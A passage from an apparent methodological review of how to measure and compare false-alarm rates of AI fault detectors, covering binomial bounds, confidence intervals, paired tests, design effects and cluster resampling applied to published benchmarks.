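Gandalf's false-alarm rate is ten times higher on the PA_Fault controls than on the ordinary criteria, with the same underlying model. Most of the ordinary criteria concern the final result, which Gandalf can inspect, while PA_Fault concentrates on actions that may appear only in the trace. Using PA_Fault figures to predict false alarms in routine grading would greatly overestimate them for Gandalf and underestimate them for Agent-as-a-Judge.

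Ordinary criteria also leave more room for interpretation. In 34 of its 44 wrong "unmet" verdicts, Sauron applied the criterion more literally than the human annotators did. In one case, a report gave a billing date as May 22 without the year, and Sauron marked the criterion unmet. The criteria in PA_Fault are narrower and come from templates, so they rarely test this kind of false alarm.

Small sets of artificial controls are even weaker evidence about ordinary use. Shueh and colleagues built a checker for the diabetes reports that their system writes. Its four rule-based checks compare a report's risk score, laboratory values, trends and citations with the underlying data. For each check, they wrote three reports with an error and three without. The checker caught all 12 errors and flagged none of the 12 clean controls. With so few controls, a 95% confidence interval for its false-positive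 rate extends to about 26%.

These checks are conventional code, so the test mainly confirms that the code handles the examples its developers thought of. Shueh and colleagues acknowledge that the cases are synthetic and don't show that the checks are reliable in a clinic. One report in their demonstration has 12 check results, so the false-alarm rate per report could be much higher than the rate per check.

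A separate check uses a language model to judge whether the medical guidelines support a recommendation. It raised no false alarms on 20 supported recommendations and caught 16 of 20 unsupported ones. Three of the four misses were verdicts of "uncertain", which the system treats as a pass. Treating "uncertain" as an alarm would raise the detection rate to 95%, but it would also cause a false alarm on any supported recommendation judged uncertain.

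### AgentChaosBench and class imbalance

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reran real systems instead of editing recordings. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, uses five multi-agent systems that do tasks such as writing a book or screening job candidates. Each system ran five inputs under each of 11 conditions: one with no fault and ten with different types of fault, such as a slow tool or a message sent to the wrong agent. That makes 275 runs, 250 with a fault and 25 controls.

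Because the classes are so unequal, a script that always answers "fault" would be right in 250 of 275 runs, or 91%. Its false-positive rate would be 100%. Zhang and colleagues avoid rewarding such a script by requiring detectors to name the type of fault and by reporting the controls separately:

| Detector | Correct fault type, out of 250 faulty runs | Controls recognised as clean |
|---|---|---|
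| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.6% | 1 of 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.6% | 14 of 25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.2% | 12 of 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.2% | 24 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.8% | 22 of 25 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at avoiding false alarms. The figures can't quite support this, because a script that always answers "no fault" would get all 25 controls right. Qwen3-14B may be good at recognising healthy runs, or it may just rarely report faults. The published accuracies show how often a detector named the right fault, but not how often it reported any fault. With that second figure, readers could calculate a proper detection rate to compare with the false-positive rate.

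The scoring counts a missing answer as wrong, so an unrecognised control is not always a false alarm. Qwen3.5-9B ran out of output space before giving a usable answer in about a third of its runs, and some of its 13 failures on the controls may be among them.

To hide the labels, Zhang and colleagues removed markers left by the injection software and withheld the folder names, which gave the type of fault. They also compared each faulty run with the clean run of the same input to confirm that the fault had left the expected signal. This check worked less well for a 15-second delay in messages between agents. Runs with the delay ranged from 26 seconds slower to 3 seconds faster than their clean runs, because the time the agents needed for their own work also varied.

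### When two clean runs disagree

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much clean runs vary. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, and in most trials one tool failed once. The "loud" faults (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The "quiet" fault returned a plausible but wrong value. A language-model judge, which wasn't told whether a trial contained a fault, assessed whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem.

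Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a quiet one. They also reported one in 26.8% of clean trials, so the quiet fault raised the rate by only 32 points.

The 26.8% false-alarm rate covers the 306 clean trials in which the tool call succeeded. In other clean trials, the simulated tools returned errors of their own, such as a failed login, and agents reported 90% of these. Kraishan rightly treats those reports as correct. If the tools returned such errors in all 78 clean trials outside the 306, counting the reports as false alarms would raise the rate to about 40%.

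To test whether a fault changed the outcome of a task, Kraishan also compared the final state of the simulated environment with the state after a clean run by the same model. But two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, with a range of 41.7% to 84.4% depending on the model. The table shows how this variation changes the apparent harm from each fault.

| Condition | Same final state as a clean run | Apparent harm if clean runs always agreed | Harm relative to the 63.3% baseline |
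|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% | 36.7 points | 0 points |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 40.4 points | 3.7 points |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 40.8 points | 4.1 points |
| Wrong value | 60.4% | 39.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 60.1 points | 23.4 points |

Only the missing tool has a clear effect when faulty runs are measured against the agreement between clean runs. Every fault seems to do serious harm when the reference is a single clean run, because clean runs also differ from one another. A detector that reported a fault whenever the final state differed from one clean run would flag 36.7% of clean runs, and only a slightly higher share of runs with timeouts.

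A noisy baseline also makes small effects harder to detect. The 95% confidence interval for the 63.3% figure runs from 53% to 73%, so this experiment couldn't reliably detect a fault that changed the outcome in only a few percent of trials.

This matters for detectors that receive a clean run for comparison. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a clean run and found that, for some faults, it included the correct one among its top three guesses far more often, with a gain of 55 points when a tool returned far too much text. But the gains they report are for faulty runs. They had only one clean run per input, so they couldn't test whether a detector would mistake ordinary variation for a fault. Their agents always chose the most likely next word, which should make runs more alike than Kraishan's, but the variable delays show that differences remained. Measuring false alarms in this setting takes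 at least two clean runs of every input, one as the reference and one as the no-fault case.

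## What a small number of no-fault runs can show about one model

In the Causely study, Claude Code and one version of HolmesGPT each raised no false alarms in three runs on a healthy shop, an observed false-positive rate of 0%. But a detector that raises a false alarm in half of its runs on healthy systems would still have about a one-in-eight chance of raising none in three runs, so three clean runs can rule out only very high rates.

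### The binomial model

The simplest model treats each no-fault run as an independent trial with the same chance p of a false alarm. The probability of exactly k false alarms in n runs is then:

P(k) = [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The part in square brackets counts the orders in which the alarms can occur. Two alarms in three runs can occur in three orders, so the probability of exactly two alarms is 3p²(1 − p).

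If evaluators pick each case at random from a larger collection, p is the average false-alarm rate over that collection, even if some healthy systems are more likely than others to cause a false alarm. The three questions in the Causely study were not picked at random, and no formula can correct for that. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, likewise warns that its bounds on robot failures do not prove robustness when conditions change. The statistical model also assumes that runs are unrelated, but repeats of one scenario tend to give similar results.

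### The bound when no alarm occurs

With k = 0, the formula shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance of seeing no false alarm at all.

| True false-positive rate | 3 runs | 12 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 73% | 28% | 4% |
| 5% | 86% | 54% | 21% |
| 1% | 97% | 89% | 74% |

In FaulT-Bench, Claude Code raised false alarms in about 11% of its answered runs on the original tickets. At that rate, a detector would get through three no-fault runs without a false alarm about 70% of the time, so Claude Code's lack of false alarms in the Causely study doesn't conflict with the FaulT-Bench result.

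To get an upper bound, one looks for the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. By convention, a rate is too high if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The bound is therefore the p that solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the n-th root of both sides gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three clean runs the bound is 63%. After 20 it is 13.9%, and after 50 it is 5.8%.

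An approximation for p is simple enough for mental arithmetic. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule works well for 30 runs, where it gives 10% against an exact 9.5%, but not for three, where it gives 100%.

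These are one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5% risk of error on the upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit after n clean runs is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n. For three clean runs, this raises the limit from 63% to 71%. Both are correct, but readers can't compare limits from two studies without knowing which kind each one used.

### Clean results when the true rate is not zero

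Two papers from 2026 apply this arithmetic to other rare events. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, a benchmark of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses. With 2,100 prompts, the chance is still 12%.

Kaur also measures how much a clean result should shift someone's belief, by comparing the result's probability under two candidate rates. For a fault detector, these might be false-alarm rates of 10% and 5%. Three clean runs are (0.90 / 0.95)³ = 0.85 times as likely at 10% as at 5%. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely beforehand should still give the 10% rate a 46% chance. After 30 clean runs, that falls to about 16%.

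The other paper, Mao's (2026) *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, shows how a result with no failures can mislead the experimenter. Mao made a tool fail at random to see how three language models would explain the failure. At the three lowest failure rates, from one in 1,000 down to one in 10,000, each combination of model and settings got 50 trials. All 90 combinations finished without a failure. At one in 1,000, the chance of no failure in 50 trials is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%, so this was the expected result. Mao calls it an empty-tail artifact, because a chart of such data seems to show an effect disappearing at low rates when in fact the experiment never triggered the event.

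The 90 empty cells are weaker confirmation of the formula than they appear. Mao compares them with the formula's prediction of 28 to 30 empty cells out of 30 at each rate. But all 30 cells at a given rate shared one random seed, which would make them copies of a single draw. If the 90 cells had been independent, the formula would give only about a 9% chance that all of them were empty.

Kaur counts harmful outputs and Mao counts failures that the experimenter injected, so neither paper provides evidence about how often fault detectors raise false alarms, but the same arithmetic applies. A detector that raises false alarms on one in 1,000 healthy systems would very probably raise none on a sample of 50, and so would many detectors with somewhat higher rates.

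### Intervals for any number of alarms

Most introductory courses teach an interval based on the normal distribution. With an observed rate r = k/n, it is:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

When there are no alarms in three runs, r and the term under the root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This wrongly implies certainty that the detector never raises false alarms. For two alarms in three runs, the interval runs from 13% to 120%.

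The normal interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is also unreliable in less extreme cases. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 test cases, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The exact interval, published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934, uses the binomial formula directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer alarms would have a 2.5% probability. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. For two alarms in three runs, the limits solve:

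- upper limit: 1 − p³ = 0.025, so p = 99%
- lower limit: 3p² − 2p³ = 0.025, so p = 9%

Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but calculates the margin of error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It contains every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) of p. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives:

[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

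With no alarms in n no-fault runs, the upper limit is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). This limit is always above zero and approaches the two-sided exact limit as n grows.

The choice of interval matters most for detectors with low false-alarm rates. For a detector with a true rate of 5% and 30 no-fault runs, the normal interval covers the true rate in about 78% of repeated studies, mainly because it shrinks to zero width whenever no alarm occurs. Wilson's interval covers it in 94% and the exact interval in 98%. The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every rate, but its intervals are wider. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes Wilson's interval as a compromise between the other two, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer it to the exact one for evaluating language models. The exact method's guarantee seems worth the extra width when somebody will use the result to claim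 that a detector is safe to deploy.

### The published counts

The table shows both methods applied to the small studies described earlier. The diabetes checks are the ones Shueh and colleagues tested on clean reports and recommendations.

| Detector | False alarms | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with or without Causely | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0–71% | 0–56% |
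| Codex with Causely | 1 of 3 | 33% | 1–91% | 6–79% |
| Codex without Causely | 2 of 3 | 67% | 9–99% | 21–94% |
| Diabetes checks, rule-based | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0–26% | 0–24% |
| Diabetes check, language model | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–17% | 0–16% |

The intervals for 0 of 3 and 2 of 3 overlap from 9% to 71%, so three runs can hardly distinguish a detector that never raised a false alarm from one that usually did. Shueh and colleagues had only three clean cases for each rule-based check, so each check's interval also reaches 71%.

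A larger study, *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026), reports that its system raised 171 alarms on 2,520 groups of healthy readings. That is 6.8%, with an interval from about 6% to 8% if the groups are independent.

With the Causely product, Codex raised false alarms in one fewer run and HolmesGPT with Claude Sonnet in two fewer, going from 2 of 3 to 0 of 3. For the larger change, Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two alarms placed at random among the six runs would be split at least as unevenly between the groups. There are 15 ways to place two alarms in six runs. Three put both in the runs without Causely and three put both in the runs with it, so the p-value is 6/15, or 0.4.

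With three runs per condition, no result could have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05, because even a change from 3 of 3 to 0 of 3 has a p-value of 0.1. Finding a significant difference with this test takes at least four runs per condition, and with exactly four, every run must change.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge the small samples but argue that large and consistent effects across configurations partly make up for them. That argument is stronger for the time and token savings than for false alarms, because two of the four configurations had no false alarms even without the product. Across all four, there were 4 false alarms in 12 runs without the product and 1 in 12 with it (p = 0.32). The product may well reduce false alarms, but there are too few runs to establish that it does.

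### How many clean runs a claim needs

Turning the bound around gives the number of no-fault runs needed to support a claim. The table uses one-sided 95% confidence.

| To support a rate below | With no alarm | With one alarm | With two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 runs | 46 runs | 61 runs |
| 5% | 59 runs | 93 runs | 124 runs |
| 1% | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |
| 0.1% | 2,995 runs | 4,742 runs | 6,294 runs |

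One alarm raises the number of runs needed by nearly 60%, and two alarms slightly more than double it. A lower confidence level reduces the number. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the reliability of trained control policies, uses 90% confidence and so needs only about 45 failure-free episodes to support a failure rate below 5%.

Existing benchmarks can't support very strong claims about a detector's false-alarm rate, even if it does perfectly on them. With one run per scenario and no false alarms, the 72 healthy scenarios in FaulT-Bench would support a claim that the rate is below about 4%. The 195 healthy controls in ORCA-bench would support a limit of about 1.5%, and the two in AIOpsLab a limit of only 78%.

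A run in FaulT-Bench cost about $0.39 on average, so 59 runs would cost about $23 and 2,995 would cost about $1,150. Building and checking thousands of distinct healthy cases would take far more work than running them.

Using the minimum number of runs is also a poor way to show that a detector is good. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% is well below a 5% limit, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without an alarm. Its chance of passing rises to 76% with 93 runs and one allowed alarm, and to 87% with 124 runs and two allowed alarms.

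Evaluators have to choose their sampling plan beforehand. *CORE-RL* suggests starting with a small sample and adding more only while certification still looks feasible. This saves runs, but the table's guarantee holds only for a number of runs fixed in advance. Suppose evaluators stop after 59 runs if there was no alarm, continue to 93 if there was, and then to 124 if necessary, and claim success at any stage where the number of alarms fits the table. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 5% would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Adding runs is legitimate if the statistical method accounts for checking the results repeatedly.

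A similar correction applies when making several claims about one model, such as one for each of ten kinds of healthy system. Each bound has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of claims. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the adjusted rule for M rates with no observed events as ln(M / 0.05) / n. For ten kinds of system, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 5.3. Supporting the claim that all ten rates are below 5% then takes 104 clean runs of each kind instead of 59.

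### Adding a prior

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a distribution that describes which false-positive rates seemed plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. The usual choice for a rate is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which acts roughly like a earlier alarms and b earlier clean runs. After k alarms in n runs it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the average of the updated distribution is:

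(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The table compares two priors. Under Beta(1, 1), every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Beta(1, 9) has an average rate of 10%, which would describe a fairly good detector.

| Result | Estimate with Beta(1, 1) | Estimate with Beta(1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any runs | 50% | 10% |
| 0 of 3 | 20% | 8% |
| 1 of 3 | 40% | 15% |
| 2 of 3 | 60% | 23% |
| 0 of 30 | 3% | 2.5% |
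| 10 of 30 | 34% | 28% |

After two alarms in three runs, the estimates are 60% and 23%, and most of that gap comes from the prior. With a Beta(a, b) prior and n runs, the estimate is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the observed alarm rate, and the observed rate has weight n / (a + b + n). A Beta(1, 9) prior counts as ten runs, so three real runs get 3/13 of the weight, or 23%. Thirty real runs would get 75%.

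The upper limits also get closer together as clean runs accumulate. After three clean runs, the false-alarm rate is below 53% with 95% probability under the first prior and below 22% under the second. After 30 clean runs, the limits are 9.2% and 7.4%, close enough that the choice of prior would rarely change a decision.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Beta(1, 1) so that the results alone determine the error bars. That is nearly true with 30 runs, but with three the prior still has 40% of the weight and pulls every estimate towards 50%. No prior is neutral with so few runs. An informed one can be useful if the evaluators state it, explain where it came from and show the result under at least one alternative. If they based it on FaulT-Bench, for example, they would be assuming that false alarms on emulated networks are a guide to false alarms elsewhere.

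### What to report

Percentages without counts, like those in the Causely study, leave out most of what a reader needs to interpret them. This omission is common. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact count and an exact denominator.

The count and the denominator also have to use the same unit. In one case that Kaur examines, Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts and found four that led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. The exact interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not give the number of harmful responses, so nobody can calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. An evaluator who runs a detector five times on each healthy network must also choose whether to count networks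 or runs. Repeated runs can also add no information. Shueh and colleagues ran their language-model check three times and got identical verdicts, so its denominator is still 20 clean cases, not 60.

An interval needs a method and a confidence level. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), which describes agents that filter false alerts from patient monitors, sets a good example by giving intervals even for perfect scores. One agent suppressed both of its false alerts, and another suppressed all three. The paper gives intervals of 34–100% and 44–100% for these results and warns against broad claims. Those limits match Wilson's method, while the exact method would give 16–100% and 29–100%.

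A complete entry for Codex without the Causely product would report 2 false alarms in 3 no-fault runs, with one run for each of three questions about the same healthy shop. It would also give the observed rate of 67% and the exact two-sided 95% interval of 9% to 99%.

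## Comparing models, and why repeated runs count for less

Suppose seven models all have a true false-positive rate of 10%, and each gets 20 no-fault runs. Each model has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of raising no false alarms. The chance that at least one of the seven raises none is 1 − (1 − 0.12)⁷, or about 60%, so most such tests would show at least one model with a perfect true-negative rate, even though all seven are equally good. The chance that at least one model raises four or more false alarms is 63%. In about 36% of tests, both happen, and the measured false-positive rates range from 0% to at least 20%.

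Small samples also hide real differences. If one of the seven models had a true rate of 5% and the other six had 10%, the better model would rank first without a tie only about 18% of the time.

More runs shrink the random spread. The gap between the highest and lowest of seven equal models averages about 18 percentage points with 20 runs per model and about 6 points with 200.

Rankings can also change with the kind of case. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, by Neuhof and Benjamini, found that the order of models on the MMLU benchmark varies substantially from one subject to another. Similarly, Claude Code went from the lowest false-alarm rate in FaulT-Bench to the highest when only the tickets changed. Extra runs on one kind of case don't show how the models would rank on another.

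### How many runs a comparison needs

The power of a comparison is the chance that it finds a significant difference when the true rates differ by a given amount. For two models with true rates p₁ and p₂, tested on separate cases, the number of runs per model for 80% power at the 5% significance level is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. To separate 5% from 10%, the part in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 430.

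| True false-positive rates | No-fault runs per model |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | about 70 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

Halving the difference between two detectors roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, which is why good detectors are hard to rank. The first row is only a rough guide because the formula relies on the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues found unreliable in small samples.

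Comparing a detector's error rate with a fixed, known rate takes fewer runs, because only the detector's rate has random error. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) uses this version of the formula for malware detectors built into hardware. For any starting rate between 1% and 99%, an operator would need more than 70,000 labelled observations to notice that a damaged detector's error rate had shifted by 0.1 percentage points.

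Leaderboards need even more runs because they involve many comparisons. Seven models make 21 pairs, so if all the models have the same false alarm rate, about one pair will appear significantly different at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 21 comparisons, distinguishing a 5% false alarm rate from a 10% rate takes about 830 runs per model instead of 430.

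### Models that see the same cases

Evaluators usually give every model the same cases, which makes comparisons more precise. If an odd setting in a healthy network misleads two models, it raises both false alarm rates but doesn't show which model is better. A paired test removes the effect of this shared difficulty.

McNemar's test compares two models' yes-or-no results on the same cases by counting only the cases on which they disagree. Let b be the number of healthy cases that only model A flags and c the number that only model B flags. If the models are equally prone to false alarms, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so b should be close to c.

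Suppose A flags 20 of 100 healthy cases and B flags 10. The result depends on how many of those cases are the same:

| Cases flagged by both | Only A | Only B | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 0.01 |

Each model has the same false-positive rate in both rows, but the difference between the models is significant only in the second. Readers can't do this calculation from published totals, so evaluators should release the result for each case.

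*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) credits the standard sample-size formula for this test to a 1987 paper by Connor. A slightly cautious simplification of the formula given in the 2026 paper is n = 7.85 × s / (p₁ − p₂)², where n is the number of cases needed, s is the share of cases on which the models disagree, and p₁ and p₂ are their true false-alarm rates. If those rates are 5% and 10% and the models have no tendency to fail on the same cases, they disagree on 14% of cases and n is about 440. If the worse model also raises four fifths of the better model's false alarms, they disagree on 7% and n falls to about 220.

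Reductions of this size seem typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that pairing roughly halves the variance of the difference. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test, but by only 8 in a paired one.

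The exact version of the test is safer when two models disagree on few questions. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of medical scanners, uses it when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. The benchmark also corrects for comparing each pair of models in nine categories, but not for the number of pairs.

### What repeats add

Three passes over the 72 healthy scenarios in FaulT-Bench give 216 runs, but repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. If a harmless firewall rule misleads an agent on the first pass, it will probably mislead the agent again on the second.

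The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are when the same case is run repeatedly. For false alarms, it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between cases. Suppose a detector has an overall false-positive rate of 10%. If ρ is 0, every case has a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm on each run. If ρ is 1, 10% of cases trigger one on every run and the rest never do, so repeating a case adds no information.

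With m runs of each case, the design effect is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 72 scenarios:

| ρ | Design effect with 3 passes | Effective sample size with 3 passes | With unlimited passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 216 | unlimited |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 154 | 360 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 108 | 144 |
| 1 | 3 | 72 | 72 |

The last column is 72 / ρ. At a ρ of 0.5, even a thousand passes would count for less than 144 separate scenarios run once each. Repeats are easy to run, but they reduce only the randomness of the detector's answers.

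Published values of ρ vary too much for evaluators to assume one:

- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions generated from each rule. The average ρ is about 0.90, so the design effect is about 40 and thousands of questions have an effective sample size of about 130. For a model with 75% accuracy, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and the top three models can't be separated.
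- *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each programming task 13 times. The design effects range from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome, which corresponds to a ρ between 0.12 and 0.95. The original power calculation had treated all pairs of runs as independent.

Both benchmarks measure correct answers, not false alarms, but the errors they reveal are common. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for related questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, notes that these standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to a design effect of nine.

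Repeated runs can be more useful in paired comparisons, because pairing removes much of the variance between cases. On a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the remaining noise from the choice of questions was typically less than half the noise from the randomness of the answers. The ratio of the two variances is then less than one to four, which puts ρ below 0.2.

### The FaulT-Bench ranking

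In FaulT-Bench, SADE raised false alarms in 51 of 210 answered runs, ReAct in 33 of 209 and Claude Code in 21 of 198. The simplest test divides the difference between two rates by its standard error, where r is the rate for both agents combined:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For SADE and Claude Code, the difference is 24.3% − 10.6% = 13.7 points and the standard error is 3.8 points, so z is 3.6. If repeated runs add no information, the effective sample is a third as large and z shrinks by a factor of √3.

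| Comparison | z if all runs are independent | z if repeats add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| SADE and Claude Code | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| SADE and ReAct | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| ReAct and Claude Code | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Only the difference between SADE and Claude Code is significant in both columns. The difference between ReAct and Claude Code isn't significant even if all the runs are independent. If their true rates equalled the observed ones, detecting the difference would take about 670 independent runs of each.

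Another figure from Tseng and colleagues helps to choose between the columns. For 8% (about 48) of the 600 combinations of scenario and agent, the outcome score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by at least 0.5 between passes. Switching between a false alarm and a correct answer usually changes the score by more than that. With three passes, the chance that the answers don't all agree is 3p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). If the passes were independent, about 41% of the 216 combinations on healthy networks would have mixed answers. But even if all 48 unstable combinations were on healthy networks, they would make up only 22% of the 216.

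This implies a ρ of at least about 0.45, a design effect of at least 1.9, and a z between 2.1 and 2.6 for the difference between SADE and Claude Code. The estimate is rough because it ignores unanswered runs and assumes that the 8% includes every combination in which any two passes differed, and that ρ is similar for all three agents. On this estimate, SADE no longer differs significantly from ReAct but probably still does from Claude Code, although a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons would require a z of 2.4.

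The 72 scenarios use only eight networks, so the nine scenarios on each network share the same harmless oddities. If all 27 runs of an agent on one network had a correlation of just 0.1 with each other, the design effect would be 3.6 and z would be 1.9. However, the agents saw the same scenarios, so a paired test would give a stronger result if they tended to fail on the same ones. The released logs contain the data for this test, which would calculate the difference between two agents' false-alarm rates on each scenario and check whether the differences are consistent across scenarios and networks.

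The value of repeated runs also depends on the question. Someone who only wants to know which agent is better on these 72 scenarios can ignore the variance between scenarios. In that case, SADE is clearly worse than Claude Code. Most readers want to know how the agents would behave on other healthy networks, and for that the number of scenarios and networks matters more than the number of runs.

### Repeated runs in searches for vulnerabilities

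*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, had 50 language models look for 50 publicly known software vulnerabilities, with ten independent runs for each combination, or 25,000 runs in total. The number of detections in ten runs varied more than a binomial model predicts, even after the analysis accounted for differences between models and between vulnerabilities. Some models found particular vulnerabilities far more or less reliably than their general ability would predict.

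The study gives the size of this effect as κ ≈ 6.8, but its abstract doesn't define κ. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, a later study from the same security company, AISLE, do define it. In their model, each combination of detector and vulnerability has its own detection rate, drawn from the distribution Beta(κp, κ(1 − p)), where p is the rate that the detector's strength and the vulnerability's difficulty predict. A smaller κ means more variation around p, and the correlation between repeats is:

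ρ = 1 / (κ + 1)

If the ICML study uses the same definition, its ρ is 1/7.8, or 0.13. The design effect for ten runs is then about 2.2, so ten runs are worth between four and five independent ones. If κ were instead the design effect itself, ρ would be 0.64 and ten runs would be worth only about one and a half. The first reading is more likely, because *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek), another AISLE study, also describes κ as a concentration parameter.

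A ρ of 0.13 would still be too low for most evaluations, because it covers only the correlation that remains after accounting for each case's difficulty, while an ordinary false-positive rate mixes easy and difficult cases. The researchers also deliberately chose vulnerabilities that models find in some runs and miss in others. This excluded the cases with the most consistent results, which would have raised the overall correlation.

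More importantly, both vulnerability studies measured missed faults. All 95 cases in *HoF-Bench* contain a known vulnerability, and Simecek and colleagues decline to call the other findings false positives because nobody checked whether they were real. False alarms could be more or less consistent than misses. A harmless condition that is always present may mislead a detector every time, while a false alarm caused by a random reasoning error may never recur. Measuring how consistent false alarms are requires repeated runs on clean cases.

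### Resampling families and choosing the unit

When cases are related, evaluators can resample whole groups of them, a method called the cluster bootstrap. They draw groups at random with replacement until they have as many groups as the original data, recalculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms a 95% confidence interval. Because related cases are always included or left out together, the interval reflects how many separate groups there are.

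*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) uses this method for models that check a coding agent's actions against a list of rules. The test included 252 clean actions, and its cases came from 44 families, each built around one development scenario. With one-sentence definitions as rules, the model Jev 1.14 interrupted 77 of the clean actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules reduced this to 12. The difference is 25.8 points, with a 95% interval of 13.2 to 40.8 from 2,000 resamples of whole families. Treating the actions as independent would give an interval of about 19.5 to 32.1, less than half as wide. The improvement is clear either way, but its size is much less certain than it would be with 252 independent actions.

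The method assumes that the families are independent and numerous enough to represent the variety of future cases. Eight networks, as in FaulT-Bench, would be too few for a reliable interval. The bootstrap also fails when there are no false alarms, because every resample then has a rate of zero and the interval has no width.

In that situation, evaluators can use the exact bound and count groups instead of runs. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) tested a fault detector on a simulated system whose components were observed at up to three levels of demand. The detector raised no stable false alarm on any of 54 combinations of component and demand level. Counting each combination separately gives an upper bound of 5.4% on the rate of stable false alarms. But the combinations came from only 20 components, and Zhu and Chang had decided beforehand to count components, which raises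 the bound to 13.9%.

The larger figure is safer if some components trigger false alarms more easily than others. It also bounds a slightly different rate, the share of components with a false alarm. By the same reasoning, the upper bound for an agent that raised no false alarms in FaulT-Bench would be about 4% if the 72 scenarios were independent, but 31% if only the eight networks were.

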